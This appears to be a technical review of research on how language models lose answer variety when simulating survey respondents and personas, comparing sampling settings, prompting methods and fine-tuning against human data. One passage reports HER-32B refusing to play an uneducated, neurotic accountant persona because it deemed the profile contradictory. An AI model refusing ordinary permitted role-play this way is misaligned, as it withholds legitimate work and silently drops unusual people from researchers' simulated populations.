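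A list of 20 answers also differs from 20 separate draws. Ten lists for the same task gave the answers in almost the same order, and the lists of coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. GPT-4o apparently arranges the answers to give the right proportions, which requires several answers in one reply. A list of one answer was as collapsed as an ordinary call, while lists of five had a TV of 0.20 or less on all four tasks tested. A researcher who kept only the first answer from each list would probably get the same answer nearly every time.

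### What a described distribution cannot supply

Percentages for each question don't show how individuals answered across questions. Suppose a model correctly reports that 60% of people support a new tax and 60% support a new road. The share who support both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. If software draws each simulated person's two answers separately, that share will be about 36%, whatever it is in reality. Both totals would be right, but the simulated people would have no consistent outlook, and any study of how the two opinions are related would fail.

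Drawing answers separately within groups, such as young Democrats, would preserve the differences between groups but not the links between answers within a group. A researcher could instead ask for the percentage for each combination of answers, but ten questions with five options each have almost 10 million combinations.

A more practical approach would be to draw the first answer, add it to the persona, and then ask for the percentages on the next question. In principle this preserves the links between answers if each description is accurate, but it needs a separate call for almost every respondent and question. The survey test by Jang and colleagues doesn't show whether this approach would work, because the test used no personas and treated each question separately.

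Meister and colleagues note that percentages are not enough for piloting a survey. Simulations of social life also need individual responses, because each person's response affects what that person does next.

### Shuffling the options and the wording

For studies that need one answer per person, Jang and colleagues propose Prompt-Perturbed Argyle (PPA). The name refers to Lisa Argyle, whose 2023 study with colleagues introduced the usual procedure of questioning personas one at a time. PPA keeps each persona's description but randomly varies the order of the options, the wording of the question, and where the description appears in the prompt. These variations give 36 combinations, and the number of calls stays the same.

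On the 100 Pew questions, PPA reduced TV from 0.46 to 0.36, a fall of 21%. In the repeated-call test, the average entropy of a persona's answers rose from 9% to 35% of the maximum. The researchers also tested the changes separately on 13 questions. Shuffling the options alone produced 60% of the improvement, rewording the question alone produced 56%, and doing both produced nearly all of it. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening phrase produced 13%.

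A TV of 0.36 is not low. An even split, which uses no information about people, had the same score in the study by Meister and colleagues. The two studies used different questions, though, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Almost any added spread lowers TV after a collapse, so Jang and colleagues also checked whether PPA adds meaningful differences between personas. Under PPA, Democratic and Republican personas gave significantly different answers to 33 of 50 questions, up from 27. Part of this increase could be automatic, because a question that every persona answers identically cannot show a party difference, and the number of such questions fell from six to two.

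Comparing the party gaps with those among Pew's respondents on 25 questions provides better evidence. With PPA, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the gap had the right direction on 19 questions instead of 16. Random noise probably would not improve these figures, though three questions is a small gain. On two open models, PPA also moved the pooled answers closer to the distribution the same model described, and they ended up closer to that distribution than to an even split.

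These checks concern groups. When a persona changes its answer because the options are reordered, the change comes from the prompt, not the person, so two of the persona's answers can vary independently. PPA restores some of the spread on each question, but no evidence shows that it produces respondents whose answers to different questions fit together.

Rewording also makes answers to open-ended questions more varied. Jang and colleagues tested four open models with ten paraphrases of questions about occupation, city of residence, news sources and political priorities. Average entropy rose by 0.98 nats, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7. The effect was largest when the original wording produced the least variety. For city of residence, Qwen3-8B went from about 1.5 effective answers to about 11. When answers were already varied, paraphrasing sometimes reduced variety.

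### The temperature needed to undo a collapse

Raising the temperature seems a simpler remedy, but a gap of 14 nats is far too wide for OpenAI's maximum setting of 2. The temperature T that would give a 70/30 split is the one that shrinks the gap to the logarithm of the intended odds:

14 / T = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847, so T = 16.5.

Other tasks would need other temperatures, as these gaps from GPT-4o show:

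| Stated proportions | Gap between the top two answers (nats) | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 3.75 | 7.3 |
| 70 / 30 | 14.75 | 17.4 |
| 40 / 30 / 15 / 10 / 5 | More than 16 | More than 55 |
| 50 / 50 | 9.21 | No finite temperature |

No single temperature setting could correct all four. An exact 50/50 split requires the two logits to be equal, and raising the temperature only brings them closer. On the 13 survey questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced TV by 0.016, about 15% of PPA's improvement.

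Researchers who can read a model's probabilities can ignore every token except the answer options and rescale the options' probabilities with any temperature, without risking nonsense. When Meister and colleagues did this, GPT-4's TV fell from 0.55 to 0.27, about the same as for its 30-answer sequences. Llama 3 70B's fell only from 0.50 to 0.47. Rescaling never changes the order of the options, so it can't correct a model that favours the wrong answer.

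### Top-p and min-p

Two other common settings discard unlikely tokens before the software draws one. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, such as 90%. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's, such as a tenth.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) introduced min-p as a way to use high temperatures without producing nonsense. In one example, the missing word names what is refracted, reflected and dispersed to form a rainbow. At a temperature of 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3%. At a temperature of 3, this falls to 34.4%, and much of the rest goes to words that don't fit. Top-p raises the probability of "light" to only 38.2%, because it keeps many of those words. Min-p keeps only "light", at 80.9%, and "sunlight", at 19.1%.

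Top-p and min-p sampling only remove options, so they can't add variety to a one-word answer. If the top two answers are 14 nats apart, a min-p threshold of 0.1 would remove the second one even at a temperature of 2. When Jang and colleagues tried four top-p settings on survey questions, the results barely changed.

At very high temperatures, min-p filters out little. If the software applies the temperature first and the threshold is 0.1, min-p keeps any token whose original probability is at least 10⁻ᵀ times that of the top token. At a temperature of 2, that cutoff is one hundredth. At 16.5, the temperature needed for the 70/30 split, it is about one part in 30 million billion, so almost any token could pass.

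### Longer texts

Temperature has more chances to change a biography than a survey answer because a biography is longer. If each of 200 tokens has a 1% chance of departing from the usual text, the biography has an 87% chance of at least one departure. An early departure, such as a different occupation, can change everything that follows. But the risk of errors also grows with length. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsensical, the biography has an 18% chance of containing at least one nonsensical token, and a 1% chance per token raises this to 87%.

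Min-p is meant to improve this trade-off. Nguyen and colleagues tested it with Mistral-7B on grade-school maths problems, where one bad token can make the solution wrong. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Temperature | Temperature only | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |

Min-p clearly reduced the damage from a high temperature, but top-p at 0.7 had the highest score in the table. Accuracy in maths doesn't measure variety. To assess variety, the paper relied on people who rated the quality and diversity of short texts, and it reported that they preferred min-p.

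Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed those ratings and reached a different conclusion. The original analysis had left out a third of the scores, those for ordinary temperature sampling. They included these scores and compared min-p with the two alternatives on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of the 12 comparisons, but in only one (quality at a temperature of 3) after a correction for the number of tests.

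Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human study. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p led in that study only at settings where it scored lower on quality and diversity than it did at other available settings. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a large set of maths tests, giving each method the same number of settings to choose from, and min-p's best results were generally no better than the other methods'.

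The two sets of results are compatible. Min-p makes a high temperature less harmful, but a user who can choose the temperature may get equally good and varied text without min-p. Its advantage at high temperatures also has limits. *Min-k Sampling*, by Ding, Li and colleagues, describes top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens), top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature.

*Turning Up the Heat* and its critique don't cover personas, but an earlier study of opinions, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, also found little benefit from changing the sampling method. It compared the variety of model output with that of the training data for the same task. In one comparison, models wrote only positive reviews of books that had received mixed ones. Changing the sampling settings or the prompting strategy was not enough to restore the range of opinion.

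### Preventing loops within one text

Some newer methods intervene while the model is writing instead of only adjusting the token probabilities. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) uses "mode collapse" to mean a failure within a single long text, where the model starts repeating a phrase or stops adding anything new. Du and Tanaka-Ishii found this could happen even when they adjusted the temperature at every step to keep the next-token entropy constant.

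Reinforced Mode Regulation changes the model's memory of the text. For each token, a transformer stores lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses to predict later tokens. The method looks for patterns in the values that persist from one token to the next. It measures persistence as a correlation, with a maximum of 1, and weakens any pattern above 0.8. Less persistent patterns stay intact, so the text can keep its topic and style.

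The main test used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, to continue an encyclopedia article about Heidegger for 1,000 tokens. The share of continuations that avoided collapse rose from 8% to 56% at a temperature of 0.7. It rose from 6% to 99% over 4,000 tokens at a temperature of 1. The texts that had not collapsed showed no significant loss of quality when language models judged them.

This method could help a model write a long life story or interview without repeating itself, but it doesn't address repetition across calls. A model could still write a hundred biographies of the same schoolteacher, none of which repeats itself internally. The method also requires access to the model's internal memory, which commercial chat services don't usually give.

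### Starting each sentence somewhere unusual

*Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, by Luo, King and colleagues, presents Recoding-Decoding, a method that aims for variety across calls. It puts a random common noun before the prompt, as in "Related to FOOD", and starts each sentence of the reply with the first three letters of a random common word, which the model has to continue. For a world history topic, "food" and "Pas" can lead to pasta and the Silk Road, while "sky" and "Tib" can lead to Tibetan sky burials.

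The method works best with an interface that lets the model continue unfinished text. On ordinary chat services, a prompt can tell the model to behave like such an interface, but this works somewhat less well. A second call then corrects the grammar, which doubles the number of tokens.

Luo and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to name five interesting battlefields and repeated the request 1,000 times. Ordinary sampling produced 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America. Recoding-Decoding produced 1,307 from around the world, and 98% of its answers were relevant. Across 50 brainstorming topics, it produced nearly all the ideas that ordinary sampling did, while ordinary sampling produced only 30% to 40% of the ideas from Recoding-Decoding. Recoding-Decoding also produced more variety than sampling at a temperature of 1.6, the best temperature they tried, followed by the same kind of grammar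 correction.

They also report that, of the four models they tested, those that scored higher on factual benchmarks repeated themselves more under ordinary sampling. GPT-5.4's widely spread random numbers seem to suggest the opposite trend, but the tasks are too different to tell whether newer models collapse more or less.

The researchers tested the method on ideas rather than people, and it doesn't account for how common each answer should be. If someone used it to write personas, the mix of occupations would depend partly on which nouns and letters came up. "Food" might produce a cook and "sky" a pilot, regardless of how many people hold those jobs.

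In a smaller test, Luo and colleagues compared the method with people on 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of answer variety. They counted how often five answers to the same prompt were all different. This happened for 15% of prompts with ordinary sampling, 85% with verbalized sampling, 95% with Recoding-Decoding, and 82% when five different people answered.

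## Comparing simulated populations with real people

A simulated population is realistic only if its members differ from each other as real people do, so getting one persona to vary its answers is not enough. Checking those differences requires answers from real people. Xiao and colleagues used the Big Five Inventory, a personality test of five traits, including neuroticism and agreeableness. Test-takers rate from 1 to 5 how well each of 44 statements describes them.

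The researchers had eight models take the test as each of 1,144 personas and compared the results with the answers of 2,058 Americans. Each persona specified a low, neutral or high level for each of the five traits, along with 21 other attributes such as age, country, occupation, hobbies and criminal record. The researchers drew 2,000 random combinations and removed 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. They kept unusual but possible people to test whether the models would preserve the differences in their prompts.

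### Coverage, evenness and dimensions

If each person's 44 answers are a point in space, a population is a cloud of points. Xiao and colleagues describe the cloud with three measures:

- *Coverage* is the share of the spheres around real respondents that contain at least one simulated person.
- *Evenness* describes how the population spreads over the region it occupies. The Hopkins statistic compares the distance from random locations to the nearest persona with the distance from personas to their nearest neighbours. In a clumped population, most random locations are far from everyone while each persona has a close neighbour, and the statistic approaches 1. A random scatter gives about 0.5.
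- *Complexity* estimates the number of independent dimensions along which people differ. It uses the fact that neighbours accumulate faster in more dimensions: doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a plane, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions.

The table also gives the effective number of answer options out of five, which is one divided by the collision probability, averaged over the 44 statements. The last four models were trained for role-play.

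| Population | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Dimensions | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
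| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.5 |

Seven of the eight models produced populations that were more clumped than the real one and varied in at most about half as many dimensions. Qwen3-4B's population came near 80% of the real respondents, but even it varied in only 7.3 dimensions.

The seven low figures are close to five, the number of trait levels stated in each persona. This is the expected result if the models based most of their answers on those levels and largely ignored the other 21 attributes. Xiao and colleagues argue that models keep only the most stereotypical attributes of a persona, but they did not test whether this explains the dimension counts. Real people with the same score on a trait still answer its individual statements differently, and a persona described only as having "high neuroticism" gives a model little basis for such differences.

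The personas from MiniMax-M2-Her vary along more dimensions than the human sample and are scattered almost perfectly at random, yet they come near only 6% of the respondents. Random answers would also produce many dimensions, so a high count is a good sign only if coverage is also high. Some of the 14.4 dimensions in the human data may also come from careless answers.

The human coverage of 1.00 is guaranteed, because the sphere around each respondent always reaches at least one other respondent. A fresh sample of people would probably score somewhat lower. The personas also came from several countries, while all the respondents were American. This mismatch could exaggerate the collapse, because a simulated Nigerian who resembles no American in the sample might resemble a real Nigerian. Xiao and colleagues argue instead that it makes their estimate conservative, since a worldwide sample would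 be harder to cover. In one check that avoids the mismatch, they gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 respondents. The model's answers still formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map where the human answers spread out evenly, but Xiao and colleagues report no coverage score for this test.

### Matching the answers but not the respondents

A simulation can match the totals from real people on every question and still misrepresent which answers go together in the same person, as in the earlier example of the tax and the road.

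Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested six models for this failure. "Silicon sample" is a common name for a set of survey respondents generated by a model. They took 100 questions from the World Values Survey, with 2,594 American respondents, and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies, with 5,453. They formed groups of at least 100 people who shared up to eight attributes, such as sex and age band, which gave 730 groups in the first survey and 603 in the second. Each model then generated 100 respondents for every group.

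The models answered one question at a time, and each prompt included up to three of the same respondent's earlier answers. This gave a simulated person some chance of answering consistently. The researchers also varied the wording of the prompts and the order of the questions.

To calculate the respondent coverage gap, Kumagae and Kaneko match each real respondent with the most similar simulated one and find the distance within which 95% of these matches fall. They then divide it by the same distance calculated among the real respondents themselves. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated respondents come as close to the real ones as another sample of people would. When they replaced the simulated respondents with 100 other people from the same group, the ratio was 1.001 on one survey and 1.000 on the other.

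The language models were compared with three statistical methods. The simplest draws the answer to each question separately, using the real group's totals for that question. A latent class model sorts respondents into two types, then does the same within each. A Gaussian copula reproduces the totals and the correlations between pairs of answers.

| Population | World Values Survey | Election survey |
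|---|---|---|
| Another sample of people | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Latent class model | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Separate draws | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six models, totals corrected | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |
| Six models, as generated | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |

All six models did worse than separate draws, whose respondents have no consistency beyond what their group shares. The comparison favours the statistical methods because they use real answers from the same people they are scored against, so a researcher with no survey data could not use them. The comparison still shows that the models' respondents were a poor substitute for the people in these surveys.

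Correcting the models' totals for each question removed part of the gap. The models then did slightly better than separate draws but still worse than the other two methods, so the remaining error must come largely from how each respondent's answers relate to one another.

Common measures don't detect this error. Among the populations with human-like totals on the World Values Survey, the average distance from people on single questions was nearly the same, between 0.08 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. An existing correlation measure gave separate draws a score of 0.994, close to the 0.995 for two halves of the human data compared with each other. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling answers among the members of a group leaves this score unchanged, because the measure compares patterns across groups and doesn't depend on which answers belong to the same person.

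The researchers also measured the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest real one, which distinguished two kinds of failure. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced respondents close to typical real people and left unusual people without a match. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b also produced respondents unlike any real person in the sample. MiniMax-M2-Her's personality answers look like an extreme case of this second failure.

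Changing the temperature made little difference. Putting all of a respondent's earlier answers in the prompt narrowed the gap for every model on both surveys, and GPT-5.4 did better than the smaller nano version. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Flash-Lite only on the election survey. None of these settings matched the Gaussian copula. But the ratio depends mainly on the real people who are farthest from any simulated one, so a population can score badly even if it represents most respondents reasonably well. Both surveys covered only the United States.

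### Adding more personas

Xiao and colleagues tested whether a larger population would fill the gaps left by one of 1,000, using samples of 50 to 1,100 of their personas. As the samples grew, the simulated populations gained little coverage and few dimensions, and they became more clumped. Human samples quickly reached the full range. They conclude that collapse comes from the model rather than the sample size.

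For a subset of their groups, Kumagae and Kaneko kept 100 real respondents per group but increased the number of simulated ones from 100 to 10,000, using three open models. On the World Values Survey, the gap, expressed as a ratio, fell from between 1.20 and 1.27 to between 1.09 and 1.13. The ratio for separate draws fell from 1.16 to 1.00. Extending the models' trend, the researchers estimate that reaching a ratio of 1 would take roughly 500,000 to 700,000 simulated respondents per group, so adding personas narrows the gap far too slowly to be a practical remedy.

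### When differences become caricatures

A simulated population can also fail because its members differ too sharply. Xiao and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how closely each persona's test scores follow the trait levels in its description. They measured it with a rank correlation, which has a maximum of 1. Five of the eight models scored above 0.9, which appears to be a good result.

In the same five models, personas described as high on a trait and those described as low formed sharply separated groups, with little variation within each. The gap between the two groups' average scores was 7.7 to 13.7 times the standard deviation within the groups, a ratio known as Cohen's d. The ratio for Qwen3-32B was 13.7. Since averages on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4 points, the standard deviation within its groups was less than 0.3 points.

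This behaviour raises fidelity scores. A model that answers 5 for every "high" persona and 1 for every "low" one keeps the groups in perfect order, while a more realistic spread makes them overlap and lowers the correlation. But low fidelity does not guarantee good coverage. MiniMax-M2-Her had a fidelity of only 0.41 and a modest effect size of 1.1, yet its coverage was the worst of all the models.

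The size of the exaggeration is harder to judge. Xiao and colleagues compare the models with ordinary differences between groups of people, usually 0.1 to 0.5, and with a convention that calls an effect of 2 "huge". But the personas were grouped by the same trait that the test measures. If people's trait scores are normally distributed and they are sorted by those scores, the effect size is about 4.1 between the top and bottom thirds and about 8.5 between the top and bottom tenths. The models clearly exaggerate if "high" means the top third, but if it means the top tenth, the lowest of the five effect sizes would not be unusual. A fairer comparison would use real people whose trait levels came from a separate test or from their own descriptions.

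### Collapse depends on the task

The populations looked quite different when the same personas rated moral dilemmas, and for two models the results on one task were a poor guide to the other. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on the personality test but used only 1.2 of the five options on an average dilemma. CoSER-Llama-8B never answered 2 or 4 on the personality test and chose 3 for 84% of the statements, but it used 4.3 options on an average dilemma, more than any other model.

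Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral ratings in any model, so the personas did not split into caricatured political camps. The instruction for each persona to judge as an impartial observer may have contributed to this. Xiao and colleagues had no human ratings of the dilemmas, so they could not establish how much ideology should have affected the ratings.

When models turned profiles into self-introductions, on average 89% of the introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% its country, but only 57% mentioned its politics, 30% its age and 23% its social class. These figures come from a keyword search, which would miss a persona's class if the introduction only implied it by describing a job. The study also had no introductions by real people, who may not mention their social class either.

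HER-32B refused to play an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, on the grounds that the profile was contradictory. The lack of education is a fair objection, but the refusal also treated the personality as unsuited to accounting. If a model refuses to play unusual people, they are missing from the simulated population before any questions are asked.

### Training models to play characters

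Fine-tuning a model for role-play can make its personas more alike. Xiao and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with CoSER-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned on material about literary characters. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16, and the effective number of options fell from 3.4 to 1.4. Exaggeration also decreased, with the effect size falling from 7.8 to 4.1, but fidelity dropped from 0.92 to 0.80.

Qwen3-32B changed in the same direction. The researchers fine-tuned it on persona data to approximate an intermediate stage of HER-32B, and its coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B, which also went through reinforcement learning, had a coverage of 0.38. It used 3.6 answer options, close to the human 3.7, and had more dimensions than Qwen3-32B, so its answers were more varied but matched fewer real people. Because the fine-tuned model only approximates that intermediate stage, the comparison can't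 show exactly how much each stage contributed.

The study does not establish why the training narrowed the populations. One possibility is that examples of characters speaking in scenes teach a model little about how different people fill in a questionnaire. CoSER-Llama-8B's shift toward the neutral answer and its wide range on moral dilemmas both fit this explanation. Skobelev and colleagues, by contrast, trained models on real survey responses and brought the variety of the models' answers close to the human level. Teaching a model to speak as a convincing character probably takes different examples from teaching it how a population's answers vary.

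Turning off Qwen3-32B's written reasoning left its coverage unchanged at 0.64. All eight models had been tuned for chat before any role-play training, so the results don't show how much of the collapse was present in the base models. The study also left out the large commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Richer descriptions can bring personas closer together

Another common remedy is to describe each person in more detail. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested this by building personas from age and gender alone, then adding education, decision-making style and background one at a time. Each persona answered the same questions about advertising, website design and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations over its answers and measured how far apart the personas were.

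The distances shrank as the descriptions grew, and they shrank by a larger percentage in the tuned models than in their bases:

| Model | Age and gender | All five attributes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 7.81 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen-72B, tuned | 14.38 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | 29% |
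| Llama-3.2-90B, tuned | 14.19 | 6.43 | 55% |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that tuning amplifies the collapse, but the tuned models' larger percentage drops mostly reflect their strong response to the simplest descriptions. With those descriptions, the tuned models' personas were much farther apart than the base models'. With all five attributes, the distances were about the same, and the tuned Llama still separated its personas slightly more than its base model did.

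That pattern fits a warning from Xiao and colleagues, who left base models out of their study because such models cannot reliably play a persona from a prompt alone. If a base model only partly follows the description, its personas will already be close together, and adding attributes can't reduce the distance between them by much. A smaller drop in distance for a base model might therefore reflect poor role-play rather than better-preserved variety, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

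Longer prompts alone do not seem to be the cause. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues described the same attributes in 12 to about 2,050 tokens, the distances varied without a steady trend. Rewording the descriptions also made little difference. Personas from two much more detailed published collections, Nemotron and PersonaHub, had average distances of 5.2 and 6.8 in the tuned Qwen-72B, compared with 14.4 for age and gender alone.

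However, personas with similar average activations may still answer particular questions differently. The 26-attribute personas that Xiao and colleagues built were very far apart on the traits in their descriptions, so a long description doesn't necessarily erase a difference that a questionnaire measures directly. The paper is also inconsistent about the average distance for Qwen-72B's five-attribute personas, which is 9.79 in a caption but 5.90 in the table.

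Bhattacharyya and colleagues used political opinions, moral dilemmas and ratings of websites to test whether demographic groups that disagree strongly in human data also disagree when models play them. The correlation between human and simulated disagreement ranged from −0.37 to 0.30 across models and tasks, whereas a faithful simulation should give a strongly positive one. However, the researchers chose pairs of groups that disagreed a lot, which narrows the range of human disagreement and would weaken the correlation even in a fairly good simulation.

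The other test asked personas to predict whether marketing emails would get many clicks or few. Personas with only an age and gender were right 70% of the time, compared with 59% for detailed profiles of likely customers and 50% for a model without personas. The same ranking held for social media posts by fashion, airline and technology brands. These results cast doubt on the idea that more detail is better, but the simple and detailed personas also described different kinds of people, so detail may not explain the difference. Each prediction was an average over many personas, so the test did not measure whether their individual reactions varied as customers' do.

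Personas differed more from one another and matched human answers better when they were built from some combinations of attributes, such as education and gender, than from others, such as politics and income. But the best combinations varied between models and tasks, and the researchers found them by searching through many combinations. Nobody has shown that they would work in a new survey.

### Repeated names, and what happens after a ban

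When a model writes the personas as well as their answers, the personas can be too similar before they answer any questions. This similarity is easiest to count in names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories, most of them written to include five objects given as pictures or words. When the prompt gave no instructions about names, two named characters from the same model had, on average, a 7.3% chance of sharing a name. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages studied.

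Asking the models to avoid clichéd names slightly increased the average rate of repetition. Telling each model to avoid its own 20 most common names reduced the chance of a shared name to about 1.6%, but part of the repetition moved to new names. Gemma 3 27B began using Hemlock, which appeared 44 times, and a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to avoid overused names repeatedly used Fitzwilliam. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the "balloon effect", because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another.

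A similar shift happened when Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to answer 42 and it switched to 37. The ban on names also made the results less realistic, as the share of characters whose first name appears in a civil registry fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, named many more of them when given the list, including 78 called Zorvath. Its chance of a repeated name rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

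A list of forbidden names could therefore make a survey team's simulated population less repetitive but also less like the public. The registries are only a partial check on this because they record real people's names, whereas the models were writing fiction, and the study had no comparable collection of stories by human authors. Its 20 models and variants included small commercial ones from OpenAI and Google but none from Anthropic.

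Giving characters different names doesn't guarantee different stories either. When the researchers removed the five objects from the prompt, the share of near-duplicate stories rose from 38% to 71%, and the stories converged regardless of the characters' names.

### The same kitchen floor in different lives

Generated life stories can resemble each other in ways that a list of attributes would not reveal. In *Synonymix*, Chen and Kumar (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b write autobiographies for 30 personas, starting from the demographic answers of real respondents to the General Social Survey. They based their prompt on an interview that psychologists use to collect life stories. The facts differed between personas, but the structure and style were very similar. Several stories mentioned a "fluorescent lamp" and a "kitchen floor", and verbalized sampling did not remove these details.

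The only full story in the paper is about a 26-year-old optometrist. As a child he sits on a cracked kitchen floor while his mother irons. Fluorescent lights buzz in his school laboratory and flicker in the break room just before he learns he is losing his job. All six scenes mention a smell, such as laundry detergent or burnt coffee. He has four siblings in his profile, but none appears in the story.

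Such details could be harmless if a researcher needs only the facts of each life. They could also affect the answers, since a model that reads 30 stories of hardship and quiet determination may give all 30 people a similar outlook. Chen and Kumar had the personas answer 108 survey questions, once from the short profiles and once from the life stories, and the answers differed. But they compared the simulated populations only with each other, not with the survey's real respondents, so it is unclear whether the stories made the answers more or less realistic. They also did not count the repeated phrases or collect life stories from real people, some of whom would presumably also mention details like a kitchen floor.

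## Trials of verbalized sampling

Chen and Kumar tried verbalized sampling (VS) on their life stories because it is meant to get more variety from a finished chat model by changing only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in the same paper as their theory that raters prefer typical text. The method doesn't depend on the theory, since asking for several answers with probabilities could restore variety whatever caused the collapse. VS needs no training or access to the model's token probabilities, so it also works with commercial chat services.

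### The procedure

With a direct prompt, a researcher might ask a model to describe a random American adult. For verbalized sampling (VS), the researcher keeps that request and adds a system prompt, a set of general instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In it, the researcher asks for five possible responses, each with a numeric probability, sampled at random from either the full distribution or its tails. For the tails, the researcher also asks that each response have a probability below a threshold, such as 0.10.

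With that threshold, a model might return these five people (an invented example):

| Person | Stated probability | Chance in a weighted draw |
|---|---|---|
| Dental hygienist in Tulsa | 0.08 | 31% |
| Retired bus driver in Baltimore | 0.07 | 27% |
| Widowed rancher in Montana | 0.05 | 19% |
| Night-shift baker in Fresno | 0.04 | 15% |
| Chess teacher in rural Maine | 0.02 | 8% |

A researcher can keep all five people or draw one of them, either with equal chances or according to the stated probabilities. The stated probabilities here add up to only 0.26, so software divides each one by that sum to get the last column.

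In most of their tests, Zhang and colleagues kept every candidate, so the probabilities the model stated could influence what it wrote but not which candidates were selected. To collect 30 poems for one prompt, for example, they made six calls that returned five poems each. Asking for more candidates per call increased variety, but asking for too many lowered quality. They asked for five per call for poems, stories and jokes, and 20 for short answers such as the name of a US state.

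They also tested two variants. In VS-CoT (chain of thought), the model reasons step by step before it writes the candidates. In VS-Multi, the model is asked for five more responses with probabilities in the same conversation, so it can see the earlier batches. Seeing earlier batches could matter for a large population, because the standard version takes 200 separate calls to build 1,000 personas, and nothing in the prompt prevents the same persona from appearing in many of them.

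### Why the form of the request might matter

Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model returns its most likely reply to any prompt, but that the form of the request determines what kind of reply this is:

- An instance prompt, which requests one person, returns the base model's single most likely person.
- A list prompt, which requests five people, returns one list of five. Picking from it at random gives each person a 20% chance, however common that person is in the base model's output.
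- A distribution prompt, which requests five people with probabilities, returns one set of people and probabilities. If the probabilities match the base model's, a weighted draw brings back the base model's variety.

The argument for VS depends on the condition in the last point, which the proof assumes. The proof constructs a reply that lists every possible response with its exact probability under the base model. This shows that a distribution prompt could recover the base model's variety, but not that a tuned model would write such a reply. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the construction requires a sufficiently accurate model, and they expect some error in practice.

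They also show that if every stated probability is within ε of the base model's, the chance of drawing each response is also within ε. But small errors add up when there are many options. Suppose a base model names each of the 50 states 2% of the time. A reply that gives 25 states 4% each and leaves out the rest is off by only 0.02 for each state, yet its total variation distance (TV) from the base model is 0.5.

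Another assumption in the argument is that the model is completely collapsed on every prompt. If that were true, all 200 calls would return the same five people, and the population of 1,000 would contain only five different personas. VS can produce a wider range only because real models are less collapsed than that.

The argument about lists also applies only to lists without repeats, since a list that repeats some answers can express proportions. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 20 answers at once, the lists matched the stated proportions as closely as percentages did.

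The best evidence for the assumption comes from a test with US states. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name states with a probability for each, and averaged the results of ten trials. The KL divergence between this average and how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text, was only 0.12. Direct prompting kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas. But this is an easy case, because a model can list all 50 states, whereas it can't list every possible American adult.

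### Poems, stories and jokes

In the creative writing tests, models wrote poems and stories that continued a given opening, and jokes on a given topic. Each task had 100 prompts, with 30 outputs per prompt. The table shows semantic diversity scores, averaged over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes.

| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 11.4 | 22.3 | 30.0 |
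| List prompting | 18.3 | 29.6 | 57.5 |
| Standard VS | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| VS-CoT | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |
| VS-Multi | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 |

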